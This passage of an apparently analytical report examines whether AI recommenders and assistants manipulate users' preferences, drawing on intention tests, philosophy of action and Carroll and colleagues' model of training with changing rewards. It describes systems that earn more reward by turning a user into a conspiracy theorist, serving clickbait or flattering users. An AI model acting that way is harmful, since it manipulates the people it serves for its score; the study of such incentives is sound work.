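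In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

The same test works for the feed. Suppose it scores a point for every hour the woman watches, and this week it must choose between showing her outrage and showing her a varied mix. She prefers the mix at first, but a week of outrage would give her a taste for it, and she would then watch more in later weeks.

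| | Hours this week | Hours later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outrage | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Varied mix | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Varied mix, if she acquires the taste anyway | 6 | 20 | 26 |

The feed shows outrage because outrage scores 25 and the mix scores only 20. If she were going to acquire the taste whatever the feed showed her, the mix would score 26 and the feed would have no reason to show outrage. So it shows outrage to change her taste, and by this definition it intends the change.

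A feed that counts only the current week can change her taste in the same way without intending to. If outrage would hold her attention for 7 hours this week and the mix for 6, this feed also shows outrage, and she acquires the same taste. But if she were certain to acquire that taste whatever the feed showed, the scores would still be 7 and 6, and the feed would still show outrage. The change in her taste is therefore a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

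The woman ends up in the same position whether or not the system intended to change her, which is a reason not to make manipulation depend entirely on intention. The test is still useful for predicting what a system will do next. If the company banned angry videos but not angry comments, the far-sighted feed might use the comments to give her the taste, even if she watched less this week as a result. The short-sighted feed would use them only if they kept her watching now.

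An intention to keep someone watching isn't enough to show manipulation. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that scores a point if a user watches, whether the content matches his taste or is addictive. The recommender intends him to watch in both cases, but its objective doesn't favour the helpful method over the addictive one. This is close to what Klenk means by indifference.

The result can also depend on which alternatives the tester considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is not working, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

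These calculations require knowing what the system expects and what it is trying to achieve. Since that is often impossible, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which checks whether the system acts differently once the outcome is guaranteed. They told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin unless they were allergic. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get them an ambulance.

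The behavioural test is guaranteed to match the original definition only if the system always responds to a change in the way that best serves its goals, and changes course only when doing so benefits it. Trained systems can fall well short of this. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play a video game where the goal was to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end. By the test, the program did not intend to get the coin, even though that was the goal of the game.

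The wording of a test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the danger more obvious. Testing for an intention to change preferences is harder, because researchers can't give a real person a taste for outrage and then see whether the feed promotes outrage less. They would probably need simulated users.

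### Permissible changes of preference

Franklin and colleagues judge influence partly by people's own wishes about how their preferences should change. They distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. They call for research and draw no exact boundary, but they favour methods that aren't manipulative, are designed with the person's interests in mind and help her towards her own goals. They also cite Colburn's argument that unconscious influences on preferences interfere with autonomy, because people who don't know what caused a preference cannot correctly understand why they have it. On this view, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction is not.

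The therapy chatbot does well by these standards, since the man asked for the change and agreed to the method. The feed does badly. The teacher is a harder case, because her pupils never asked to love poetry and some might have preferred not to. A rule that people must request any change to their preferences would forbid much of education. Colburn's condition also seems too strict if it applies to every preference. Few people can explain why they like the food they grew up with, but that doesn't mean anyone manipulated them into liking it.

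In a 2023 series of essays on what she called the value change problem, Nora Ammann warned that AI systems might cause illegitimate changes in people's values and might also prevent legitimate ones. A chatbot that discussed only what its user already cared about would not manipulate her into new interests, but it would also never help her discover one, such as poetry.

### Asking people whether they approve

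Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want before a change, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats approval as important, describing rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs."

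Successful manipulation can also make a person approve of the change. If the flattering assistant has taught the man to hear criticism as hostility, he will approve of the change and dismiss anyone who doubts it. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly changed participants' answers about their views. Participants often altered their views to match the false record. If people can adopt opinions they never expressed, their approval of a change that took months is weak evidence that the change was legitimate.

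One remedy is to ask what people think of a change once they understand how it came about, which is the test that separated the runner from the fox. Approval that survives an explanation is better evidence but not proof, because Zaire understood the advertisements and they still affected her. Another remedy is to ask what people would approve of if they had full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing these conditions already involves meta-preferences, which can change too.

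Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, since the system has not yet affected them, and it gives the right answer for the therapy chatbot. But people may ask for changes that nobody should help them make, such as becoming less troubled by cruelty. Carroll and colleagues also note that platforms have a direct conflict of interest with some of their users' wishes. For example, a company earns less from a user if it helps her spend less time on its feed.

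Researchers can also examine the system rather than the user's approval. Klenk suggests comparing the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A simple version for the flattering assistant would be to show it a good business plan and a bad one. If it praises both equally, its praise gave the man no reason to think well of his plan, whatever he now says about it. This test works because testers can often tell a good plan from a bad one. It is much harder to apply to his new preference for advisers who praise him, because testers would first have to agree on how much praise a person should want.

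## What it takes for an intention to determine an outcome

A company can manipulate its users without meaning to. The four-step argument predicts a different failure, in which designers have clear intentions that no longer determine what happens. Comparing what a company intended with what happened is not a reliable test for this failure, because an intention can come true by luck or have a large effect without coming true.

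### Reasons as causes

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people's reasons for acting are also causes of what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains his argument with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry would also like a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get one there, so either desire would give him a reason to go. On Davidson's view, the haircut is his actual reason because wanting it caused him to go.

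Companies often have several reasons for a design choice. A firm might want to make its assistant warmer both to encourage lonely people and to sell more subscriptions. If it acted only because of the sales forecast, its concern for lonely people did not determine the outcome, even if the assistant turns out to help them.

Some philosophers deny that reasons are causes and think that reasons explain an action by giving its purpose. They still have to distinguish the reason a person acted on from one she merely had, and they can do so by asking what she would have done if each reason hadn't applied. Mary eats asparagus for her health, not its taste, if she would refuse it if it were unhealthy but would eat it even if it weren't delicious. We can test the firm's reasons the same way, by asking whether it would have made the assistant warmer if warmth hadn't sold.

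Davidson saw that having the right cause isn't enough to make an act intentional. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that loosening his hold would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens it. His wish caused exactly what he wished for, yet he didn't let go intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired on purpose and got the death he wanted, but he didn't kill his victim intentionally. Philosophers call such routes from an intention to a matching result "deviant causal chains".

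Suppose a company builds an assistant to make lonely people more sociable by practising conversation with them. The users find these conversations so tedious that they go out to see their friends instead, and by the end of the year they enjoy company much more than they used to. None of this would have happened without the company's intention, and the result is what the company wanted. But the company was lucky, like the gunman, and its success is no reason to expect that its next product will work.

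### Plans and guidance

One common remedy is to require that the outcome follow the agent's plan. This excludes both earlier cases, since the gunman didn't plan on pigs and the company didn't plan on boredom. But plans can be vague. A company that trains a model on users' ratings has little idea how millions of small adjustments will add up to a helpful assistant, so almost any way the training could go fits its plan. We can rule out boredom only because the company had at least decided that people would use the product.

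The climber's case needs a different remedy because his plan, if he had one, was simply to loosen his hold. Several philosophers point out that his movement wasn't sensitive to what the task required. If the rope had been stickier, someone letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently, but the unnerved climber would not have. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that both of Davidson's cases persuade us because the agent lacks control: the climber loses his grip, and nobody can steer a herd of wild pigs.

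Di Nucci prefers Harry Frankfurt's idea that people act when they guide their movements as the movements happen, whatever caused them. Guiding doesn't require constant effort. Frankfurt describes a driver who never touches the controls while his car coasts downhill, because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively.

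By this standard, a company can control an assistant that it hardly ever adjusts. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, although it had released the update despite its testers' misgivings. But a company that can guide its assistant may not be able to guide its users. If the update had given some people a lasting taste for flattery, restoring the old model would not have removed that taste.

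Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the problem of deviance, but most proposals support the ordinary idea that control takes more than a good result, and that either the plan or the agent's ability to correct mistakes has to explain that result.

People also do things they never intended by doing things they did intend. In another of Davidson's examples, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. Davidson held that this is one action with three descriptions, and that it is intentional only under the first two. Likewise, OpenAI intentionally changed a reward signal in April 2025 and thereby unintentionally encouraged flattery.

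### Chains that run through other people

Several steps separate a designer's intention from an outcome. The company trains a system, the system talks to users, and the users decide what they like and what to do about it. Philosophers of action call causal chains that pass through another person's decisions "heteromesial". Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, traces the term to John Bishop, who used it for chains in which one person's intention leads to the matching behaviour through another person's intentional actions.

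The best-known example comes from Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads a woman's intention from her brain and decides to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry it out. Her arm rises as she intended, but whether it rises is up to him. Bishop argues that this remains true even if the neurophysiologist makes it his policy always to match her intentions.

The person who intervenes does not have to want exactly what the first person wants. In Buckareff's example, Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist called Mary intervenes to make sure that Maria gives to some famine charity, not necessarily Oxfam. Buckareff holds that Maria has lost control of her donation even though it goes to Oxfam.

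The intermediary can also be a device. Buckareff imagines one implanted in a woman that carries out her intentions whenever they agree with its designer's. The device has no intentions, but it would still take control away from her, because it "would be implementing the intentions of its designer by proxy." An AI system could therefore implement its designers' intentions whether or not it has any of its own.

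Some intermediaries leave a person in charge. A prosthesis that replaces damaged brain tissue lets its owner make decisions again. Helpers who have pledged to serve someone's goals regardless of their own wishes resemble the prosthesis. Buckareff thinks these helpers would share responsibility for the result.

Designers do not necessarily lose control when other people are involved. Bishop's worry is about how people move their own bodies, which they normally do without anyone's help. For more distant results, people rely on each other all the time. A woman who posts a birthday present sends it intentionally, even though the courier could decide to throw it in a ditch. She can rely on him because what he does with the parcel depends on what she wrote on it. Likewise, it matters for designers whether users' choices depend on what the designers intended.

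### Testing for a difference

The best-known theory of this kind of dependence is David Lewis's. He proposed it in 1973 and revised it fairly radically in 2000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Under the basic test in Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), an effect depends on a cause if it would occur given the cause and would not have occurred without it. For example, if Suzy throws a rock at a bottle with nobody else around, the bottle breaks, and it would have stayed whole if she hadn't thrown the rock.

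The simple test goes wrong when something else would have produced the same outcome. If two rival companies had been about to release equally flattering assistants in April 2025, people would have been flattered even without OpenAI's update, and the test would imply that the update made no difference. One remedy is to ask what would have happened without the rivals. Lewis's later version of the test also takes into account when and how an effect occurs, since the rivals' assistants might have flattered people a month later, for example, and about different things.

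Interventionism makes the test more like an experiment. Tierney and Glick explain in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* that one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention changes the first variable in a way that affects the second only through the first. This guards against mistaking a correlation for an effect. For example, users of a warm assistant may want more warmth than other people do because they chose the assistant for that reason. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to warmer and colder settings, so the settings must have produced the difference in how much people wanted AI companionship.

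To test whether a company's intention determines what people want, we can imagine the company with a different aim but the same staff, budget and users, and consider whether people would end up wanting something else. This is a thought experiment, since nobody can assign intentions to companies at random.

A result can pass this test even if its dependence on the cause is very fragile. Lewis described sending a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The person who would otherwise have got it takes another job, displacing somebody else, and so on. Many of these people meet and marry different partners as a result, and eventually someone is born who would never have existed without the letter. That person's birth and death depend on the letter, but also on countless other things, such as how long a great-grandfather lingered in the bar where he met his future wife. By contrast,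 a shot through the heart at close range would kill the victim in almost any ordinary circumstances.

Woodward calls the letter's effect sensitive and the shot's effect insensitive, and argues that people find highly sensitive causal claims odd or misleading even where the dependence is real. Whether the effect would still have followed the cause under slightly different conditions matters much more than the number of steps between them. Many physiological changes occur between a shot and a death, but listing them doesn't make the death any less certain. Woodward says that when human behaviour is involved, people care especially about whether the connection would still hold if someone's choices changed.

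This suggests a plausible reading of the claim that designers' intentions will stop determining outcomes. The intentions might still make a difference, but only in the way that Lewis's letter did. A choice made in training the first assistants could affect what people want decades later, but it could have had a different effect if a few thousand users had made slightly different decisions.

Other people's choices can also strengthen the connection between an intention and an outcome. Tierney and Glick describe a mafia boss who hires an assassin, who then decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. They call a causal relation more reliable if, in fixed circumstances, more of the possible changes to the cause would make a predictable difference to the effect, and more stable if it survives more changes in the circumstances. The assassin's decision is more reliably connected to the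 murder, because he can choose the day and the method, while the boss can choose little more than whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is more stably connected, because if the victim skips dinner on Thursday, poisoning that dinner achieves nothing, but the assassin still has a reason to try again on Friday.

Users whose preferences have changed might play the assassin's part. If a company gets users to prefer assistants that challenge them, they will complain when an update makes the assistant too agreeable, and some will look for a more argumentative one elsewhere. They would be protecting the outcome the company first intended, perhaps after the company had lost interest in it.

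### Measuring how much of an intention gets through

Causes also differ in how closely their effects match them. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, propose measuring this with information theory. Suppose a company is equally likely to aim for users who prefer to be challenged or users who prefer to be reassured, and users always end up preferring one or the other. Someone who doesn't know the company's aim is missing one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. The measure is how much of that bit she can recover from what users ended up wanting.

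If the outcome matches the intention with probability *p*, whichever intention it was, the remaining uncertainty is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), and the outcome carries 1 − *H*(*p*) bits of information about the intention. When *p* is 0.9, *H*(*p*) is about 0.47, so the outcome carries about 0.53 bits.

| Outcome matches the intention | Information about the intention | Does the intention make a difference? | Could the company be in control? |
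| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | Yes, a large one | Yes, if it happens roughly as planned |
| 60% of the time | 0.03 bits | Yes, a small one | Hardly |
| 50% of the time | 0 bits | No | No |
| 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | Yes, a large one | No |

A company that gets its way 60% of the time does only ten percentage points better than it would with no influence, because users' preferences would match its intention half of the time if they settled at random. At 60%, the outcome carries only about an eighteenth as much information about the company's intention as it does at 90%.

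In the last row, users nearly always end up wanting the opposite of what the company intended. Perhaps an assistant that constantly challenges people makes them want reassurance, while constant reassurance makes them want an honest opinion. Anyone who knew the company's intention could predict the outcome as confidently as if the plan had worked. The intention therefore makes as much difference as it does in the top row, but the company has no control because it doesn't know that its efforts backfire. If it knew, it could aim for the opposite of what it wanted and succeed 90% of the time.

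Griffiths and colleagues show that the measure isn't well defined without a probability for each state of the cause, so the example needed the assumption that both intentions were equally likely. If the company were 99% certain to aim for challenge, and users' preferences still matched its intention 90% of the time, the outcome would carry only about 0.02 bits of information about that intention. The company would be just as good at getting what it wanted, but there would be little left to learn about its intention. A low figure can therefore mean either that intentions have little effect or that companies all intend much the same thing.

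### Diana and Ernie

An outcome can be the designer's doing even if it comes about because other people want it. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a clear case in a well-known thought experiment, which *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011) quotes in full.

A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote, a fertilised egg, inside a woman called Mary. Diana's universe is deterministic, meaning that its state at any moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. She knows the state and the laws, and works out that a zygote with exactly this make-up will grow into a man who will then judge, after careful thought, that a certain action is best, act on that judgement, and so bring about the event. The man, Ernie, turns out as planned. He is mentally healthy, well informed and unusually self-controlled,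 and nobody has forced any of his relevant attitudes on him. In a later refinement, Diana also plans everything else he does.

Mele builds an argument about free will on this story:

1. Because of the way his zygote came about, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way any normal zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
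3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

Whether or not this argument succeeds, the story assumes that Diana's intention can determine an event through what Ernie values and decides. Her plan relies on his values, so they don't obstruct it. She has full control over the event, because it happened just as she planned, and she would have made a different zygote if she had wanted something else to happen.

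Diana's control over Ernie doesn't require strict determinism. Kearns describes a universe in which Ernie has a small chance of becoming incapacitated every few seconds. He never does, and he does everything Diana planned. Kearns uses this case against Mele's argument, since manipulation that leaves something to chance is not obviously like being determined by the laws of nature. The case also shows that a designer can act through someone's values without being certain of the result.

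In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer tells the story without a designer. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they name the baby Ernie. Thirty years later, he does what Diana's Ernie does. Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible, and thinks it would make no difference if his parents had wanted a child, or even if they had conceived him to bring about that act. In another version, a random-number generator determines whether a robot implants the zygote in Mary or the zygote goes to another woman. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana and sees no reason to judge Ernie differently. He accepts premise 2 but doubts premise 1, because someone who starts with the robot will conclude that Diana's Ernie is responsible too. He regards the result as a stalemate, since nothing in the argument favours starting with Diana.

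The intentions of Ernie's creator matter to who determined the event, though Fischer may well be right that they have no bearing on Ernie's responsibility. The robot's Ernie and Diana's Ernie could have the same thoughts and do the same thing for the same reasons, but only Diana's would have acted differently if his creator had intended something else. Similarly, if someone who uses an assistant has come to love being challenged, her answers to even careful questions may not show whether the company brought this about on purpose. Researchers would also have to find out what she would have come to love if the company had been aiming for something different.

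### Replies to premise 2

Other philosophers accept that Ernie isn't responsible but deny that his case is like an ordinary person's. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, points out that a zygote alone could never guarantee thirty years of behaviour. Ernie will meet a great many people and situations, so Diana has to choose a zygote and circumstances that are "made for each other." Nobody has matched ordinary people to their circumstances in this way. Schlosser therefore thinks Diana manipulates Ernie indirectly, although she never interferes with him once he exists.

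Arranging some circumstances is more serious than arranging others. Schlosser separates circumstances that form a person in childhood, circumstances that later transform her in ways for which she is partly responsible, and circumstances that only elicit traits she already has. If Diana only arranges an occasion on which a man called Eduard makes and breaks a promise, he still seems responsible, because he was already that sort of person. If she arranges everything that made him that sort of person, Schlosser's intuition is that her involvement clearly matters. An AI system could arrange circumstances of any of these kinds. A shopping assistant that shows a jazz lover a new record elicits a taste she already has, while a tutor that talks to a child every day for ten years may help form the child's tastes.

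Tierney and Glick discuss a reply by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define an action's source as the cause most invariably connected to it. If Danny finds a wallet and decides to keep the money, his decision is the source, even though he would have changed his mind if a police officer had appeared. If Diana designed someone to keep the money, she would have planned for the police officer, so her decision is the source rather than that person's. Tierney and Glick object that one person's decision can be the more reliable cause and another's the more stable, as with the assassin and the boss, which leaves it unclear whose decision is the source. Judging designers does not require choosing one source, because the boss and the assassin both affected whether the victim died, and a company and its users can both affect what people want later.

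Ordinary people's judgements of a manipulated person also depend on whether they think he is acting on his own values. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova describes experiments by Chandra Sripada about a scientist, Dr Z, who takes a baby, Bill, from an orphanage and scripts all the major events of his childhood so that he will grow up wanting to kill Mrs White. Bill does kill her, and endorses what he has done. Participants held Bill more responsible when the story added that he had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had core values that permitted killing her. Most of them then said that he had killed her of his own free will. These answers concern Bill's responsibility. The added details don't weaken Dr Z's influence and, if anything, make Bill more likely to kill Mrs White.

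### What designers lack

Unlike any company, Diana has complete knowledge and acts in a deterministic world. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that even in a deterministic universe with physical laws like ours, no one inside it could predict the future perfectly. Information can't travel faster than light, so a predictor can't yet know about distant events that will affect the outcome. They imagine someone who sets up 5,000 dominoes to fall over 500 seconds and then switch on a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. Just as she topples the first domino, a solar flare leaves the sun, and 500 seconds later its radiation reaches the earth and disables the switch. However well she understood the dominoes, she could not have known about the flare when she started.

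Companies don't fully understand their own models, let alone the people who use them, and a scandal or a rival's new product can change what people want within a week. Nobody could determine what millions of people will want in thirty years by choosing the right reward function today.

Designers don't have to settle everything at the start. Schlosser finds Diana's control of Ernie through his zygote "truly and utterly incredible", and contrasts it with a version in which she keeps watching him and changing his circumstances as he grows up. That version needs far less foresight, because she can correct her mistakes. Dr Z works in much the same way, and in the story he has already succeeded with five other children. A company that reads its users' feedback, edits its instructions and retrains its models is closer to Dr Z than to the woman with the dominoes, and has something like the guidance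 of Frankfurt's driver.

Corrections only keep an outcome close to what the company wants when it makes them. If the company has changed its mind since it formed its original intention, perhaps because its users have changed theirs, its corrections may achieve what it now wants while moving the outcome away from what it first intended.

### A link in the chain

Diana's intention still determines the event, even though Ernie's values stand between them. Causes in general can work indirectly like this. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, a review of Woodward's book, describes a set of neurons and counts neuron D as a direct cause of neuron E's firing. Neuron C affects E only indirectly, but it is still what Woodward calls a total cause, so we can say that D made E fire without denying that C did too.

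In the same way, users' changed preferences can decide what a company builds next while the company's earlier intention remains a cause. If that intention helped to produce the preferences, it influences what gets built through them. In that case, the users' control over the product doesn't show that the designers have lost control, because the users' preferences are partly a result of what the designers intended.

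Extra links can weaken an influence, though. Suppose that users' preferences match the company's intention 90% of the time, and that later products match users' preferences 90% of the time. If the company affects the later products only through users' preferences, and the two kinds of mismatch are independent, those products match its original intention 82% of the time. This includes the 81% of cases where both links hold (0.9 × 0.9) and the 1% where both fail and the errors cancel out (0.1 × 0.1). Information about the intention falls from 0.53 bits after the first link to 0.32 after the second, so most of the influence remains.

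A company's aim stops influencing later products only if one of the links between them has no effect. If users come to want reassurance equally often whether the company aims to challenge or reassure them, the later products carry no information about that aim, however closely they follow users' wishes.

The four-step argument therefore depends on its second premise, that designers' intentions do not determine the direction in which preferences change. Those intentions could still determine outcomes even if people's preferences changed greatly and played a large role in later decisions. Showing that designers have lost their influence would require evidence that preferences move in much the same direction whatever designers intend. That could happen if, for example, the usual ways of training AI systems all reward the same changes in users.

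## How training can reward changing people's preferences

Suppose one company wants its video feed to educate people and another wants its feed to entertain them, but both train their feeds with a reward for every click. If the feed that earns the most clicks is one that gives people a taste for outrage, training will push both feeds towards it. The companies' different intentions will then have no effect on what users come to want, because neither company built its intention into the reward.

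Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when training favours changing people's preferences. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. A fixed function suits a video game, whose scoring rules never change, better than it suits a person, who may score the same recommendation differently next year, perhaps because of what the system has shown her. Carroll and colleagues therefore introduced the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), in which the reward function can change and the system's actions can help to change it.

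### A model with changing rewards

A DR-MDP has five parts, written ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩.

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world outside the person's head, such as which posts are on her screen.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states she could be in. A single cognitive state, θ, includes everything about her that affects how she judges the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
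- *A* is the set of actions open to the system.
- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability that the world and the person will be in the states *s*ₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁ at the next step, given their present states and the action *a*ₜ that the system takes now.
- *R*θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the number of points that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step. There is one such function for every θ.

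A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, *H*, is the number of steps over which training adds up the points.

θ is broader than a preference because it includes beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues accept that it would be strange to say someone's reward function changed because she just ate breakfast and doesn't want another. But methods that learn rewards from human feedback pick up hunger, mistakes and moods along with preferences, and cannot reliably separate them. A system that raises its score by changing θ might therefore be cheering someone up or misinforming her without changing her preferences.

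As the baseline for judging influence, Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π₀, which always does nothing. Under this policy, the person passes through some sequence of cognitive states, and the probabilities of the possible sequences make up what they call her natural reward evolution. Another policy influences her if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ at step *H* − 1 | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ at step *H* − 1 | π₀)

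A training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores highest on it influences the person. If at least one of the highest-scoring policies did not influence her, a designer could choose that policy without lowering the score.

This definition doesn't require the system to aim at the change. The short-sighted feed described earlier gave a woman a taste for outrage only as a side effect of holding her attention, but its objective still creates an influence incentive because its best policy changes her preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose a broad definition because side effects can be harmful.

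### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob begins with no liking for such material. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his original state whenever the system does nothing. He gives each action these points:

| | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
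| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the designer trains the system to maximise the total points Bob gives, with Bob scoring each step as he feels at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward, and write it as the sum of *R*θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) over steps 0 to *H* − 1. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences when she sees the post.

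The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, because the original Bob judges it. It earns 100 for each later one, because Bob has changed. After two steps, the system has 0 points and would have had 20 for doing nothing. After three, it has 100 and would have had only 30. Over a horizon of *H* steps, showing conspiracy theories earns 100(*H* − 2) points and doing nothing earns 10*H*, so influencing Bob earns more whenever the horizon is three steps or longer. Over ten steps, it earns 800 points, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

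The designer asked for a system that satisfies Bob, but the system earns the highest total reward by changing him. It may turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though the designer never asked for that.

Whether this outcome is good depends on which Bob judges it, the original or the later one. The original Bob would give three steps of conspiracy theories a total of −300 and three steps of inaction a total of 30. The later Bob would give them 300 and −300. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

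The same numbers also fit a case where influence seems welcome. An AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she gives a nudge −100 points. Once exercise has given her energy, she gives each further nudge 100. Many people would approve of this trainer and disapprove of Bob's recommender, yet the two DR-MDPs are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a training method may be unable to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence using the rewards alone. They compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count and find drawbacks in all of them.

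The result of this example depends on the scores chosen, and the model does not specify how many points either version of Bob may use. A sceptic might object that if the original Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should subtract far more than 100 points for the first push, and even more when the horizon is longer. But the later Bob could then raise his own scores to keep the conspiracy theories coming, and the two would outbid each other forever.

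In another of their examples, a person prefers inaction to influence in both of her possible cognitive states, by the same margin. In the first state, she gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. In the second, which influence produces, she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Over two steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10 points, while influencing her and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to move her into the state in which she rates everything higher. Similarly, if a company trains a system on satisfaction ratings, the system could raise its score by making users easier to please, even if no user wants this before or after the change.

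### When influence pays in the long run

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the result for a simple class of cases. There are finitely many states, chance plays no part, and the person has only two cognitive states, an original θ₀ and a changed θ₁. One particular action changes her, and nothing can change her back. (Bob falls just outside this class because he can recover.)

Let *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, starting from the state *s* with the person in state θ:

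*r̄*(π, *s*, θ) = lim (*h* → ∞) of (1/*h*) × (total real-time reward over *h* steps)

Now let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*₁ the state just after the change. Their Theorem 1 concerns cases in which some policy π satisfies

*r̄*(π, *s*₁, θ₁) − max *r̄*(π′, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person. In these cases, maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In other words, if the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person could ever be brought to give, a sufficiently far-sighted system scores best only by changing her.

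The proof constructs a policy that changes the person as soon as possible and then follows π. Changing her may lose many points, but it takes a fixed number of steps, and a fixed loss affects the average less as the horizon grows. For any given policy that leaves her alone, once the horizon *h* is long enough, the constructed policy scores more than ε*h* points higher over *h* steps. There are only finitely many policies that leave her alone, so some horizon is long enough for all of them. For example, if changing someone loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step, the extra points make up the loss after 1,000 further steps.

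The theorem supports part of the second premise of the four-step argument, that designers' intentions do not determine the direction in which preferences change. The designer's goals do not appear in the theorem. If most people give higher ratings when they are in a certain frame of mind, every company that trains for long-run ratings will face the same incentive, whatever it hopes to achieve.

But the theorem doesn't show that designers are powerless. It applies to one objective, and a company can choose another. Its condition can also fail, since people may be as hard to please after a change as before. And it describes the policy with the highest score, which training may never find.

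### Why short horizons do not solve the problem

If influence increases reward only in the long run, one remedy is to train systems to look only one or two steps ahead. This works for Bob, because over two steps doing nothing still scores 20 points and influence scores 0. A short horizon can also rule out some kinds of influence. For example, a system trained on single replies has no opportunity to change what someone wants if doing so takes twenty conversations.

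However, some influence increases clicks at first and reduces them later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which draws a click today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the whole feed. Suppose that honest news gets 3 clicks a day and clickbait gets 5, but that a reader who has fallen for clickbait gives only 1 click a day from then on. A system with a one-day horizon always shows clickbait. Over two days, showing clickbait first gets 5 + 1 = 6 clicks, while showing news first and clickbait second gets 3 + 5 = 8. A system that plans for ten days shows news for the first nine and clickbait only on the last, when there are no later clicks to lose.

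A longer horizon makes clickbait less rewarding, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But it might also reward other kinds of influence, such as slowly building a user's habit over months. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

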